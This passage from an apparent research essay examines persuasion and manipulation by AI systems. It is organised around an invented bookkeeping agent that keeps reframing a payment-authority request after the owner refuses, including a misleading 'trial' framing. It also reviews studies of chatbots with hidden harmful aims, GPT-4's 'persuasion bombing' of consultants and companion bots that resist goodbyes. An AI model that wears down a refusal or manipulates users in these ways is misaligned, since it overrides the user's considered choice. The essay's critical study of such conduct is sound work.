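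The comparison between 13 and one also overstates what pressing achieved. Clinicians chose whom to press and may have picked parents who seemed persuadable. The 2015 paper had too few cases to adjust for such differences. The researchers also counted clinicians who offered fewer vaccines or a later date as not pressing, and a parent who accepts such an offer has little reason to accept every vaccine that day.

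Nor can the 47% be divided into parents who were convinced and parents who gave in. The researchers put "He really needs these shots" in the same category as "Whooping cough can be a killer in the kid under 1", although the first merely insists and the second gives a reason. To tell them apart, a study would have to assign parents at random to insistence or to information, and ask what they believed before and after. It would help to ask again at the next visit, when nobody was pressing. (Whether doctors should press parents at all is a separate, ethical question.)

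### When pressing backfires

People sometimes resist a request because they feel that someone is trying to take a choice away from them, which psychologists call reactance. Advertising has a related idea called wear-out, which is that a message can stop working, or start to annoy people, after they have seen or heard it too often. Either effect would lower p with each attempt, whereas fatigue would raise it.

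UT Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes research by the psychologist Marlone Henderson in which a plain request could work better than door-in-the-face, depending on how abstractly people were thinking. Henderson warns that the technique might turn some people away from good deeds altogether.

In the vaccine study by Opel and colleagues, 26% of parents resisted when the clinician took vaccination for granted ("Well, we have to do some shots"), compared with 83% when the clinician asked an open question such as "What do you want to do about shots?" The researchers had expected the opposite. But only 64% of the parents who got the presumptuous opening rated the visit highly, compared with 96% of those who got the open one. Clinicians may have saved the open question for parents they knew to be doubtful, so the opening need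 not have caused the difference in resistance. Still, an approach that more people go along with may also leave more of them dissatisfied, so the rate of agreement is not enough to judge it by.

Among parents who resisted, 79% rated the visit highly whether or not the clinician pressed them further. But with 19 parents in each group, a moderate drop in ratings could easily have gone unnoticed.

In interviews reported in *Parents’ and Health Professionals’ Attitudes to Advancing Primary MMR Vaccine Administration*, health visitors challenged undecided parents but tended to drop the subject with those who were firmly opposed. One said of such parents, "Then I don't give it many attempts." They wanted to keep the family's trust, since the family might need them for other things. The interviews are evidence of what experienced people fear, but they don't measure reactance. They do suggest that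 pressing someone can harm later conversations, which a study of one conversation will miss.

New wording could delay wear-out because each message looks fresh. It could also worsen reactance once the person realises she has been answering the same request all along.

### Saying yes and acting on it

A person can say yes to end a conversation and then do nothing. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (Feeley, Anker and Aloe, 2012) compared the technique's effect on what people say with its effect on what they do. Across 78 comparisons, the technique's correlation with spoken agreement was 0.126. If about half of all people agree, that means roughly 56% agree with the technique and 44% without it. Across 39 comparisons that measured action, the correlation was 0.052, or about 53% against 47%, and not statistically significant.

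The meta-analysis suggests that many of the extra agreements the technique produced never led to extra action. In a press release, the University at Buffalo (2012) interpreted the findings to mean that people who agree to help don't often go on to do it. The meta-analysis doesn't quite show that, because it measures how much the technique adds to a plain request, not how many people keep their word, and the studies of action were partly different from the studies of agreement.

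The gap between spoken agreement and action is smaller in newer data. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.14 for spoken agreement and 0.08 for action, and the correlation for action is now statistically significant. The review also found that the technique increased spoken agreement more when fewer people would have agreed to a plain request. If the extra agreement comes from reluctant people, it would make sense for fewer of them to follow through.

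Some techniques produce agreement that people act on. Dolinski describes an experiment in which Cialdini and colleagues invited students to take part in a study and waited until they had agreed before telling them it started at seven in the morning. Of these students, 56% confirmed and 53% turned up. Of the students who knew the time from the beginning, 31% agreed and 24% turned up. People who have agreed to something may feel obliged to go through with it, even when the terms get worse.

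When an AI agent acts for someone, agreeing to something is nearly the same as having it done. People get out of many half-hearted promises by doing nothing. Someone who has agreed to volunteer and regrets it, for example, can stay at home. But once an owner has authorized an agent to make payments, it will make them despite her reluctance unless she goes back and withdraws her permission.

### How many times

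None of these experiments took people who had clearly refused a request and assigned them to hear one, two or five more framings of it. Dolinski's students heard one further request, for a different favour. Boster and colleagues let the asker continue for as long as the person kept objecting. Other researchers have studied people who hadn't decided. Laura Shay and colleagues, for example, recorded 43 consultations about the HPV vaccine with parents whom The Hospitalist describes as unsure.

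In the vaccine films, nine parents accepted as soon as the clinician pressed them. Clinicians pressed only three of the remaining ten again, yet 13 of the 19 parents had accepted everything by the end of the visit. So at least one parent seems to have agreed after the clinician stopped pressing.

A proper test would start with people who understood a request and refused it. It would vary how many more times they were asked, and whether each new request repeated the old words, used new words or added a new fact. It would also check a week later who still wanted what they had agreed to. Without such a test, nobody can say whether someone who refused becomes more or less likely to agree between the second message and the fifth.

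## What is known about persuasion by AI systems in conversation

In most experiments on human persuasion, the asker follows a script, whereas a language model writes each message afresh and can adapt it to the person's last reply. Researchers have measured how much conversations with such models change people's beliefs and, less often, their behavior. Most participants wanted advice or were debating a public issue, unlike the owner, who had already refused a request.

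### Does it help to know who the user is?

A model given someone's age, job or personality might tailor its framings to that person. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in online debates with 900 participants, where some opponents received sociodemographic data about the person they were debating. According to systems-analysis.ru's *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a summary of the study, GPT-4 with this data had 81.2% higher odds than a human opponent of shifting a participant's opinion towards its side.

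systems-analysis.ru also describes this as an 81.2% higher persuasion rate, which is a larger claim. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a human opponent shifts 30 people in 100, which makes the odds 30 to 70. Raising those odds by 81.2% means shifting about 44 people, whereas raising the rate by 81.2% would mean shifting 54.

The figure also combines two differences, because the opponent was a machine and it had the data. To find out what the data adds, researchers have to compare the same model with and without it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence from political messages as mixed. It cites a 2024 study by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, in which generic messages were persuasive and tailoring didn't reliably improve on them, and work by Sandra Matz and colleagues, in which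 matching messages to people's psychological traits did help. The effect may therefore depend on the subject and the kind of data.

Hackenburg and other colleagues later compared several ways of making a model more persuasive in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). Personalization made a small difference compared with post-training (further training of a model that has already learned to write) or filling messages with factual claims. The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive.

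If this carries over to the bookkeeping agent, the agent would persuade the owner more effectively by piling up facts about invoices than by studying her personality. Everything it told her in the invented case was true, but a model trained to get agreement might not stay that accurate, and an owner who hears ten figures in a row is unlikely to check them all.

Shen and colleagues' own experiment was about everyday advice rather than politics. In it, 1,035 people in the US and the UK each picked a question, such as "Should I start investing?", and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as getting people to spend more, while others had a helpful hidden aim or none. Some versions also had access to the participant's answers to a questionnaire about demographics, values and personality. Before and after the conversation,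 participants rated how true they thought a related statement was, from 0 to 100.

The average rating rose by 3.3 points, but the median change was close to zero and individual changes varied widely. The average covers all versions of the model, so it understates the effect the harmful ones could have.

Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict how far each person's rating would move. When GPT-4o was given the conversation and the starting rating, its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the real changes. Adding the personal profile left this almost unchanged, at 0.45, and only one of the four models clearly improved. This suggests that the conversation already contained most of what these models could use to predict the change, though a profile could still help a model persuade someone.

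An AI system can also have a large effect without personal data about the user. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave a model a harmful hidden aim but no personal data. The 250 people who talked to it without any warning moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief it was promoting. The conditions favoured the model, because the researchers used the eight statements that had produced the largest changes in the earlier experiment and offered each person topics on which they had weak beliefs and little confidence.

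### Adapting to the objection just made

In these studies, personalization means giving the model stored information about a person. An agent can also adapt to the objection the person has just made, without any stored information. The owner's remark that she likes to see money before it leaves is probably more useful to a persuader than her age or line of business, which her file might include.

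Researchers test personalization by comparing conversations in which the model has a profile of the person with conversations in which it doesn't. The model can adapt to what the person writes in both, so the comparison measures only what the profile adds. That effect could be small even if adapting to objections had a large effect.

Before each message, the agent built by Smith and colleagues reasoned about the person's latest reply and chose at most one of 17 tactics and at most one hidden aim. It stopped using a tactic after three uses. It also had instructions to back off when the person resisted, which the bookkeeping agent did not do. Researchers could measure the effect of this adaptation by comparing an agent like this with one that sends the same arguments in a fixed order.

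Stored data can also make a message more informative. The bookkeeping agent could tell the owner about 1,200 euros in late fees only because it had her accounts. A finding that "personalization" works wouldn't show whether people responded to relevant facts about their situation or to a tone that suited their personality.

### What happens when users challenge a model

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied how GPT-4 responded to management consultants from Boston Consulting Group who doubted its answers. The consultants used the model to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh describes the results in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, where one of the researchers teaches.

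When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If the consultant pressed further, it apologized, flattered him and promised more effort and openness, but kept its conclusion. In response to further questions, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and friendliness. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

Published accounts differ on how many consultants took part. Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, a 2026 article for Harvard Business Review, gives 244 consultants, and Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* adds a count of 132 attempts to validate the model's output. These figures are consistent if 244 consultants took part and 72 of them challenged the model a total of 132 times. The prompt count also fits this reading, since 4,339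 prompts average about 18 each for 244 people but 60 each for 72. If this reading is right, about 70% of the consultants never challenged the model, and the findings about escalation come from the minority who did.

Skills4Good AI also claims that every challenge led to escalation, never to a correction. One reason for caution is that the researchers defined persuasion broadly. According to Walsh, it included apologizing for errors, showing calculations, citing figures and telling the user "You are correct in your assessment". A model honestly answering a question would do several of these things. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" is asking for more reasons, so a good reply would include some.

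A model that kept its conclusion when the objection was sound would be better evidence of a problem. Walsh writes that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions "even when they were wrong". But Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, doubts that the task had a correct answer. He points out that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor. In a case about a fictitious company, several brands could be defensible investments, and a model that changed its recommendation whenever someone objected would be no more useful than one that defended it.

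This objection doesn't excuse everything GPT-4 did. If a consultant's pushback was weak, the model could have explained why. Apologies, flattery and large amounts of material don't help him judge the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes the model flooding users with unrequested data and analyses, which could overwhelm them and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

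Downes also objects that the researchers studied a GPT-4 model from 2023. Newer models may behave differently, but the age of the model studied is not evidence that they behave better.

The situation also differs from repeated reframing because the consultants had asked for a recommendation and then questioned it, which invited some defence, whereas the owner had refused a request from the agent. Even if the consultants' questions drew out more persuasion than they wanted, the owner's refusal gave the agent less reason to continue.

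### Newer models and "doubling down"

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1,000 scenarios, such as helping someone choose between two purchases. Each model received a hidden aim and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o played the user in all 13,000 conversations, each four turns long, and also scored them for 15 kinds of manipulation, from 0 to 10.

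One of the 15, "doubling down", means persisting in a wrong conclusion after the user has explicitly pointed out the error, and it resembles the behaviour that Randazzo and colleagues describe. GPT-4o found no case of it in any of the 13,000 conversations. Yue and colleagues think this is probably because safety training penalizes such open confrontation. The models more often used less direct methods, such as avoiding a clear judgment or treating a real problem as a sign that the user was too sensitive.

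The zero for doubling down is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can double down only if it has made an error and the user has pointed it out. The instructions for writing the consumer scenarios ruled out any option that was obviously better, so there may have been few clear errors to point out, and Downes's objection applies here too. The simulated users also had weaknesses, such as limited knowledge or a habit of relying on others' advice, that could make them less likely to object.

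The definition of doubling down also leaves out repeated reframing. The bookkeeping agent's claims were true, so it could have sent the owner 50 more messages without defending an error. A benchmark could then give it a score of zero for doubling down, even if the messages exhausted her.

Other features of the test could have raised the scores. The scoring model was told that even one extra sympathetic sentence could count as manipulation, and that it shouldn't give zeros lightly. Its total scores had a correlation of 0.46 with those of human annotators, so the two shared only about a fifth of their variation. The simulated users were also told to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the tested model targeted their weaknesses, so how often they gave in is weak evidence of how often people would.

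Comparisons between models are more useful, since all 13 were tested with the same scenarios, users and scoring. Five of the models stood out for general ability on a public ranking in May 2026. Four of them (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2) averaged more than 30 points out of 150 for manipulation, significantly more than all the others. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored significantly lower than those four, so a capable model isn't necessarily highly manipulative.

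Instructions from the company that deploys a model can also affect how manipulative it is. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to prioritize a particular outcome, such as steering the user to one option, its score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. When they told it to give complete information and respect the user's autonomy, those scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted.

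The type of manipulation also changed as conversations went on, with blurred definitions more common in the early turns, invented facts in the middle, and emotional pressure towards the end. GPT-4 likewise moved from statistics to apologies and flattery when the consultants kept questioning it. The two studies are too different to establish a general pattern, but they give auditors a reason to read the last messages as carefully as the first.

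### False explanations can persuade

Valdemar Danry and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model's deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than its honest ones did. An explanation can therefore change someone's mind without improving her understanding. This fits Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, in which a listener adopts a false interpretation because it better explains the facts she already has.

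Persuasive conversation can also move people towards the truth. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which talking to an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. A change of mind after a conversation therefore doesn't show whether the person's beliefs became more accurate.

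For the bookkeeping agent, this means that the owner's yes is poor evidence that the explanation was good. A company that kept whichever explanation got the most agreement could end up with a false one, even if nobody meant to deceive. A teach-back question would help only if someone compared the owner's answer with what the authority allows, because she might repeat a false explanation perfectly.

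### How users respond

Smith and colleagues showed warnings to another 238 people while they talked to the manipulative model. After its third reply, a notice appeared saying that the chatbot could be manipulative, and labels under its messages named the kind of pressure each one used. People could also open a message to see the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. They moved 3.3 points towards the promoted belief, compared with 15.3 points among those who saw no warnings.

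The unwarned participants seem to have noticed little. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the model's intentions as good at 5.0, while those who saw the warnings gave it 3.5. Both groups also became about 11 points more confident in their final ratings. A user's trust and confidence are therefore poor evidence that a model has treated her fairly.

Even people who received warnings seldom told the model to stop. The researchers sorted all 1,927 of their messages by how they responded to the model. In 40.5% the person did not resist, in 28.4% they argued with what the model had said, and in only 4.6% they challenged its motives. People explicitly refused or set a firm boundary in 127 messages (6.6%), about one for every two people, and ordered the model to stop manipulating in only eight.

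The 6.6% figure probably misses some refusals, because the category for short or passive replies covers both agreement and refusal and includes "just declining" as an example. But many of the model's messages offered advice without asking for anything, so there was often nothing to refuse. We therefore can't use the figure to estimate how often users would turn down an AI agent that asks for permission. A lack of explicit refusals is also weak evidence of agreement, since people who knew about the manipulation often carried on as normal.

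People who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in resistance accounted for about 8% of the variation in belief change. It isn't clear which caused which, because someone who is already being persuaded has less reason to argue.

The warnings also relied on information that ordinary users wouldn't have. The interface took its labels from the model's own plan, which recorded the tactic it had chosen before writing each message. Smith and colleagues had considered detecting tactics from the text alone, but when two of them labelled the same 100 replies, their agreement scores were between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was no higher than 0.11.

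Detecting manipulative wording also doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Shen and colleagues applied four existing automatic methods to their 1,035 conversations, and most of the resulting scores had almost no relationship with how far people's beliefs had moved. The best score, a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14. A company that screens its agent's messages for manipulative language could therefore miss conversations that change people's minds and flag others that have no effect.

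### Belief, action and permission

Salvi and colleagues' debates and the "levers" experiments concerned opinions on public issues. Shen and colleagues and Smith and colleagues measured everyday beliefs, such as whether paid mental health apps are better than free practices. Randazzo and colleagues studied whether professionals would accept an analysis. None of these studies measured whether people gave an AI permission to act on their behalf.

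People's beliefs don't always match what they agree to. The owner could come to believe that the authority would save her 24 hours a year and still refuse it, or she could agree just to stop the messages, without changing any belief. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the warnings lowered people's opinion of the model's ethics more than they lowered people's intention to follow its advice.

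A few studies come closer to measuring action. Shen and colleagues describe an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which models given hidden aims moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Models given only a hidden aim were nearly as effective as those also told which psychological strategies to use. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Donors are acting on a request, so this result is closer to the owner's case than any measure of opinion. But the owner would be authorizing payments she hadn't yet seen, while a donor knows what she is giving.

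None of these experiments took people who had refused a request and randomly assigned some of them to hear it again in new words. The closest is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which studied chatbots that tried to keep people talking after they had said goodbye. In the study, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell, to which it gave one of six replies at random. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages when it replied with an ordinary goodbye, and 3.6 when it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

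Among people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 42.8% answered politely and 75.4% repeated that they were leaving, so the number of messages would have been a bad measure of how many people wanted to stay. The experiment shows that a reply chosen for its effect can keep people talking after they have said they are leaving. It can't be used to estimate how many would reverse a considered refusal, because the participants said goodbye on the researchers' instructions and the chatbot was trying to prolong a conversation, not to get permission for anything.

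## Telling clarification from manipulation

The persuasion experiments measure how far people's views move, but a good argument can change someone's view more than a trick can. We need an account of manipulation to judge whether the bookkeeping agent wronged the owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Some newer accounts focus on the manipulator's attitude instead. Most of these accounts allow for manipulation without lying, so the agent could have manipulated the owner even though all five invoice messages were true.

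### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision. Either the target isn't aware of the influence, or the influencer has made it hard to notice by undermining assumptions that people can usually rely on. They also think influence is manipulative only if the influencer intends to hide it.

Susser and colleagues illustrate this with someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one version, her friends keep putting fine martinis in front of her until she gives in. In the other, friends who know she worries about her weight agree among themselves to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues think only the second group manipulated her, even though she made a better decision, because she could see what the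 first group was doing and take it into account when deciding.

By this standard, most of what the agent did wasn't manipulation. The owner knew throughout that it wanted the authority. Nor is it suspicious in itself to change approach after a failure. Susser and colleagues describe a car dealer who argues that her sales team would earn more commission by working late in summer and, when the argument fails, offers overtime pay. They count both as persuasion because she acts openly. (Overtime pay is a new offer, though, and the agent's "trial" was not.)

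The fourth message, about other firms, is harder to classify. It resembles a campaign by the state of Minnesota that told citizens 90% of Minnesotans pay their taxes, in order to get the rest to pay. Susser and colleagues call that campaign plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed the figure, because the purpose may have been hidden even though the figure was true. The owner almost certainly understood the fourth message's purpose, since it came with another request, but she couldn't see why the agent had chosen it. She might reasonably assume that a bookkeeper mentions other firms because their experience is relevant to hers, when the agent mentioned them because bringing up late fees hadn't worked. If the designers meant to exploit that assumption, the influence was hidden.

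By the fifth message she had probably noticed the pattern. A company that tests its wording on other users first hides much more from her, because she sees only one message and can't notice a pattern.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that this definition lets a victim undo the manipulation just by noticing it. Suppose a car salesman invites a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the car. If the buyer recognises the appeal to his pride, no manipulation has taken place under this definition, although the salesman would have treated a less alert customer the same way. Klenk concludes that whether someone acts manipulatively should depend on what he does, not on how his target reacts. Susser and colleagues partly answer this objection by speaking of "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.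 An auditor can look for those without knowing what the owner noticed.

### Faulty beliefs, attention and feelings

Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that a manipulator tries to lead someone astray by getting her to have beliefs, desires or emotions that he himself regards as less than ideal for her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Noggle's ideals are that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and people should not give too much attention to things that are less relevant to their choice.

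The ideal for attention matters most when every message is true. The agent mentioned the late fees, which cost the firm 1,200 euros last year, but not the risk of paying a false invoice. A false invoice for 4,900 euros would cost about as much as four years of late fees. Whether the omission distorted the owner's view depends on how often she would catch a false invoice that the agent would pay. If that would happen less than about once in four years, late fees are the larger expected cost, so it was reasonable to stress them.

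The fifth message could also have given her a false belief. Someone who hears the word "trial" after refusing four times may well think the agent is now asking for less. On Noggle's account, that would be manipulation if the agent or its designer expected her to make this mistake.

Noggle's account fits this case awkwardly because it judges the influence by the manipulator's own standards. Werner (2024) calls it the most significant attempt to define manipulation from the influencer's side in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. But under this account, a salesman who sincerely believes that late fees matter more than anything else can leave a customer with a badly distorted picture without counting as a manipulator. A language model may have no view on the matter at all, and its developers have never seen the owner's accounts. Anne Barnhill's version uses ideals that are objectively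 in the target's interest. To apply it, an auditor would have to know whether the authority was good for the owner, which is what the owner and the agent disagreed about.

Both versions depend on how an influence affects a person's state of mind, so repetition matters only if it changes that state, which it might. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a suggestion by Michael Cholbi that people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. In a 2025 book, Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement. That would apply to the owner if she agreed while still thinking she should refuse. But she may have sensibly decided that granting the authority was worth it to be left alone. In that case she would have made no mistake, but it would be strange to clear the agent of manipulation for that reason.

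### Pressure and wearing down

Nagging is one of the ten tactics in the encyclopedia's opening example, but it doesn't fit either of the accounts above. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and his parents need not believe anything false when they give in. Other philosophers therefore count some kinds of pressure short of coercion as manipulation. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that influence becomes manipulative when its main aim is to "procure or engineer the needed assent" by pressure on someone's motives, rather than to convince her in good faith.

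Software can put pressure on a user even if it is always polite. In an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. The owner has no such worry about her agent, but if it keeps asking until she says yes, agreeing is the only way to end the interruptions. A button that silenced further requests would remove much of this pressure, even if the wording of the messages stayed the same.

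*Manipulativeness*, by Baron, examines the character trait rather than the single act. She uses Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices, and treats manipulativeness as one of those vices. It is a tendency to go too far in influencing others, whether in the amount, method, timing, target or purpose of the influence. A person with the opposite vice withholds useful advice, or lets a drunk friend drive home without trying to stop him.

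This approach works well for judging a sequence of messages. A decent bookkeeper might send any one of the five, but sending all of them to a client who has explained why she is refusing would show poor character. Keeping quiet when the client says something false about her own working day would also count against the bookkeeper.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample close to our case: someone keeps giving rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that she doesn't want to hear them. This is too much influence, but it doesn't seem to be manipulation. Similarly, an agent that sent the owner 50 sound arguments would be annoying, and it might wrong her by ignoring her wishes, but it wouldn't be manipulating her. We therefore need to know whether the messages gave her reasons, not just how many there were.

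### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own account, someone manipulates another person if he aims to get her to do something by a certain method and chooses that method without regard to whether it reveals to her any reasons she has for doing it. He would have used the method even if it had revealed none. Klenk first called this carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that the word wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy, when they are often clever and plan in detail. Klenk now prefers "indifference".

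The accounts disagree about a case that Klenk borrows from Barnhill. A father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. Over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk counts this as manipulation. Susser and colleagues wouldn't, because the father hides nothing. It doesn't fit Noggle's 1996 definition either, because the father thinks she ought to feel guilty.

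A search over framings fits Klenk's definition almost exactly, because whether a description reveals a reason has no role in the procedure.

It is unclear whether software can be indifferent or intend anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses an algorithm that tries out variations of a platform's interface and keeps those that increase some targeted behaviour. It could easily arrive at influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that manipulation needs no intention, others that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense. We could also blame the designers for taking too little care to prevent it. That is the most useful answer for the invoice case, because designers can change what the agent looks for. Klenk suspects that machines may be unable to aim at revealing reasons, since most can't grasp causes. But if that made every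 attempt by an AI to influence someone manipulative, the word would no longer help us distinguish the second message from the fifth.

Klenk suggests a counterfactual test, which he applies to notifications in the meditation app Headspace. We ask whether the designers would have chosen the same notifications if these had not revealed any reasons to be mindful. (He writes that "no" indicates manipulation, but this looks like a slip, because under his definition it should be "yes".) The agent would have sent the fifth message whether or not it revealed a reason, but this is probably true of the second message too. If the agent's only aim was to get a yes, it would have brought up the 24 hours even if the owner had already known the figure.

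Klenk can explain how five true messages can be manipulative together, but his explanation applies equally to the one that helped her. He also accepts that much ordinary selling is manipulative in his sense, though he doesn't think all of it is wrong. The definition used here counts only wrongful influence as manipulation, so indifference is a warning sign but doesn't prove manipulation.

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) questions the common view that a manipulator must bypass or subvert the target's ability to reason. The owner may have reasoned well about each message she received, and the fault, if there was one, lay in how the agent selected the messages. Claudia Mills similarly says that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works.

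### The case for persistence

There are good arguments for the agent saying more after the first no. When we give someone reasons, we treat her as a person who can weigh them and change her mind, and Susser and colleagues call persuasion the paradigm of respectful influence. Dropping the subject at the first sign of disagreement can be condescending, and it can leave her with a mistake. If the agent had stopped after its first message, the owner would have kept her mistaken belief about how long her approvals took, which was the reason she gave for refusing.

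There is also no special reason to treat her first answer as her real view. She was responding to one description of the authority, and any description frames the choice in some way. A doctor, for example, has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. If the first description puts a patient off and the doctor stops there, the patient will have decided because of how the choice happened to be worded.

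*Evidence-Based Persuasion* (Shaw and Elger, 2013) makes a stronger claim about medicine. It rejects the widespread assumption that doctors act unethically when they change their patients' beliefs, and calls persuasion an essential part of modern practice. In a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Evidence-based persuasion*, Shaw and Elger distinguish three kinds of persuasion. Doctors must always remove biases. They may usually recommend a course of action and give evidence and reasons for it. Only in rare cases may they create new biases, which could amount to unethical manipulation.

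*Ethical Considerations if Doctors Persuade Patients* reports on a study in which older women had mixed views about doctors persuading patients. Some supported persuasion because it could benefit patients' health, while others wanted patients to make the final decision and opposed it whatever the benefit. The women were more willing to hear about other patients' experiences, but they rejected guilt trips and scare tactics. They accepted persuasion much more readily when ignoring the doctor could lead to serious harm, such as an injury from a fall.

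Choosing a new description because the last one failed isn't manipulative in itself. Good teachers and others who explain things well do this. A doctor who tries a different comparison shows the patient no less respect than one who repeats the same sentence more slowly.

### A new reason or another description

The answer to the last argument depends on what counts as a failed explanation. In teach-back, an explanation has failed if the patient can't restate it correctly. The agent counted a description as failed if the owner said no. By that measure even its second message failed, although she had accepted the correction.

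A new reason gives a person something more to consider, and it is useful even if she still refuses. The late fees were a new reason, and the owner might have used the information to approve her invoices sooner. A new description that the agent chose only because she rejected the last one may give her nothing but another chance to say yes. The "trial" was probably a description of this kind. A message can be both a new reason and an attempt to get a yes, since an agent looking only for a yes will sometimes find a good reason. The owner should be glad of the reason, but it doesn't make the agent's search a good way to treat her.

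This distinction is largely consistent with Shaw and Elger's position. The correction about the 24 hours counts as removing a bias, or at least an error, and mentioning the late fees counts as recommending something and giving reasons. Calling the old terms a trial creates a new bias if it makes her think the terms have changed. Their argument therefore supports the second and third messages but does little to justify the fifth.

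Some framing is unavoidable, but that doesn't entitle the agent to pick whichever framing gets the owner to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this point with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door so that the rival will miss his interview. If the agent's first description was an unlucky one, a fairer remedy is to show the owner several descriptions at once and let her compare them.

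### Four questions for a transcript

An auditor has to judge cases before philosophers agree on what manipulation is. Barnhill has argued that, for many purposes, defining manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompts the charge and asking whether it is a problem. The accounts above suggest four questions of this kind. Each has counterexamples, so a bad answer calls for a closer look but doesn't prove manipulation by itself.

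*Does the message add a fact or correct a stated error?* If it does neither, the person has no new information, and something else must explain any change in her answer. But a true fact can still mislead. Suppose the agent tells the owner that a nearby firm closed after a supplier sued it over an unpaid bill. If that firm had owed the money for two years, its closure has little relevance to invoices paid a few days late. Repeating facts the person has already heard can also be proper. When a patient answers a teach-back question wrongly, the doctor may have to give the same facts again in simpler words, so a wrong answer like this should count as a stated error.

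*Would the system also correct a mistaken yes?* Someone who wants a person to understand has as much reason to correct a mistaken yes as a mistaken no. Suppose the owner had replied, "Yes, since it only covers my usual suppliers." An agent that wanted her to understand would tell her that it covers new suppliers too, while one that only wanted her agreement would thank her and start paying.

This question distinguishes explaining from persuading better than it distinguishes persuading from manipulating. A human bookkeeper might mention the late fees only because his client had refused, and that would be fine. A company could also program its agent to send all five messages to everyone, whatever they answered. The agent would then continue after a yes, but the word "trial" would be just as misleading.

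*Does it include the reasons against the request?* This question tests for the skewed attention in Noggle's account. A short correction, such as one that multiplies six minutes by 240 working days, needn't include a warning about fraud, so it is fairer to ask this about the whole conversation. The drawbacks mentioned must also be serious. An agent could write, "The only downside is that you may miss looking at your invoices," and appear balanced while leaving out the false invoice for 4,900 euros. At a minimum, the agent should address the reasons the user gave for refusing. The bookkeeping agent answered the user's first reason, that approvals take hardly any time, but never her second, that she likes to see money before it leaves.

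*Could the agent disclose why it chose this framing without losing the effect?* This question comes from the idea of hidden influence. The agent could have written, "I am telling you about the 24 hours because you said that approvals take hardly any time," and the correction would have been just as useful. If it had written, "I am calling this a trial because my other descriptions didn't get a yes. The terms are the same as before," the framing would very likely have been less effective. Smith and colleagues tested warnings that disclosed a chatbot's tactics, and found that they greatly weakened its influence.

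The father in Barnhill's example could disclose everything and still make his daughter feel guilty, so a framing can still work after full disclosure and be unacceptable. Disclosure can also stop harmless influence from working. For example, a doctor who jokes to calm a nervous patient would spoil the joke by explaining its purpose.

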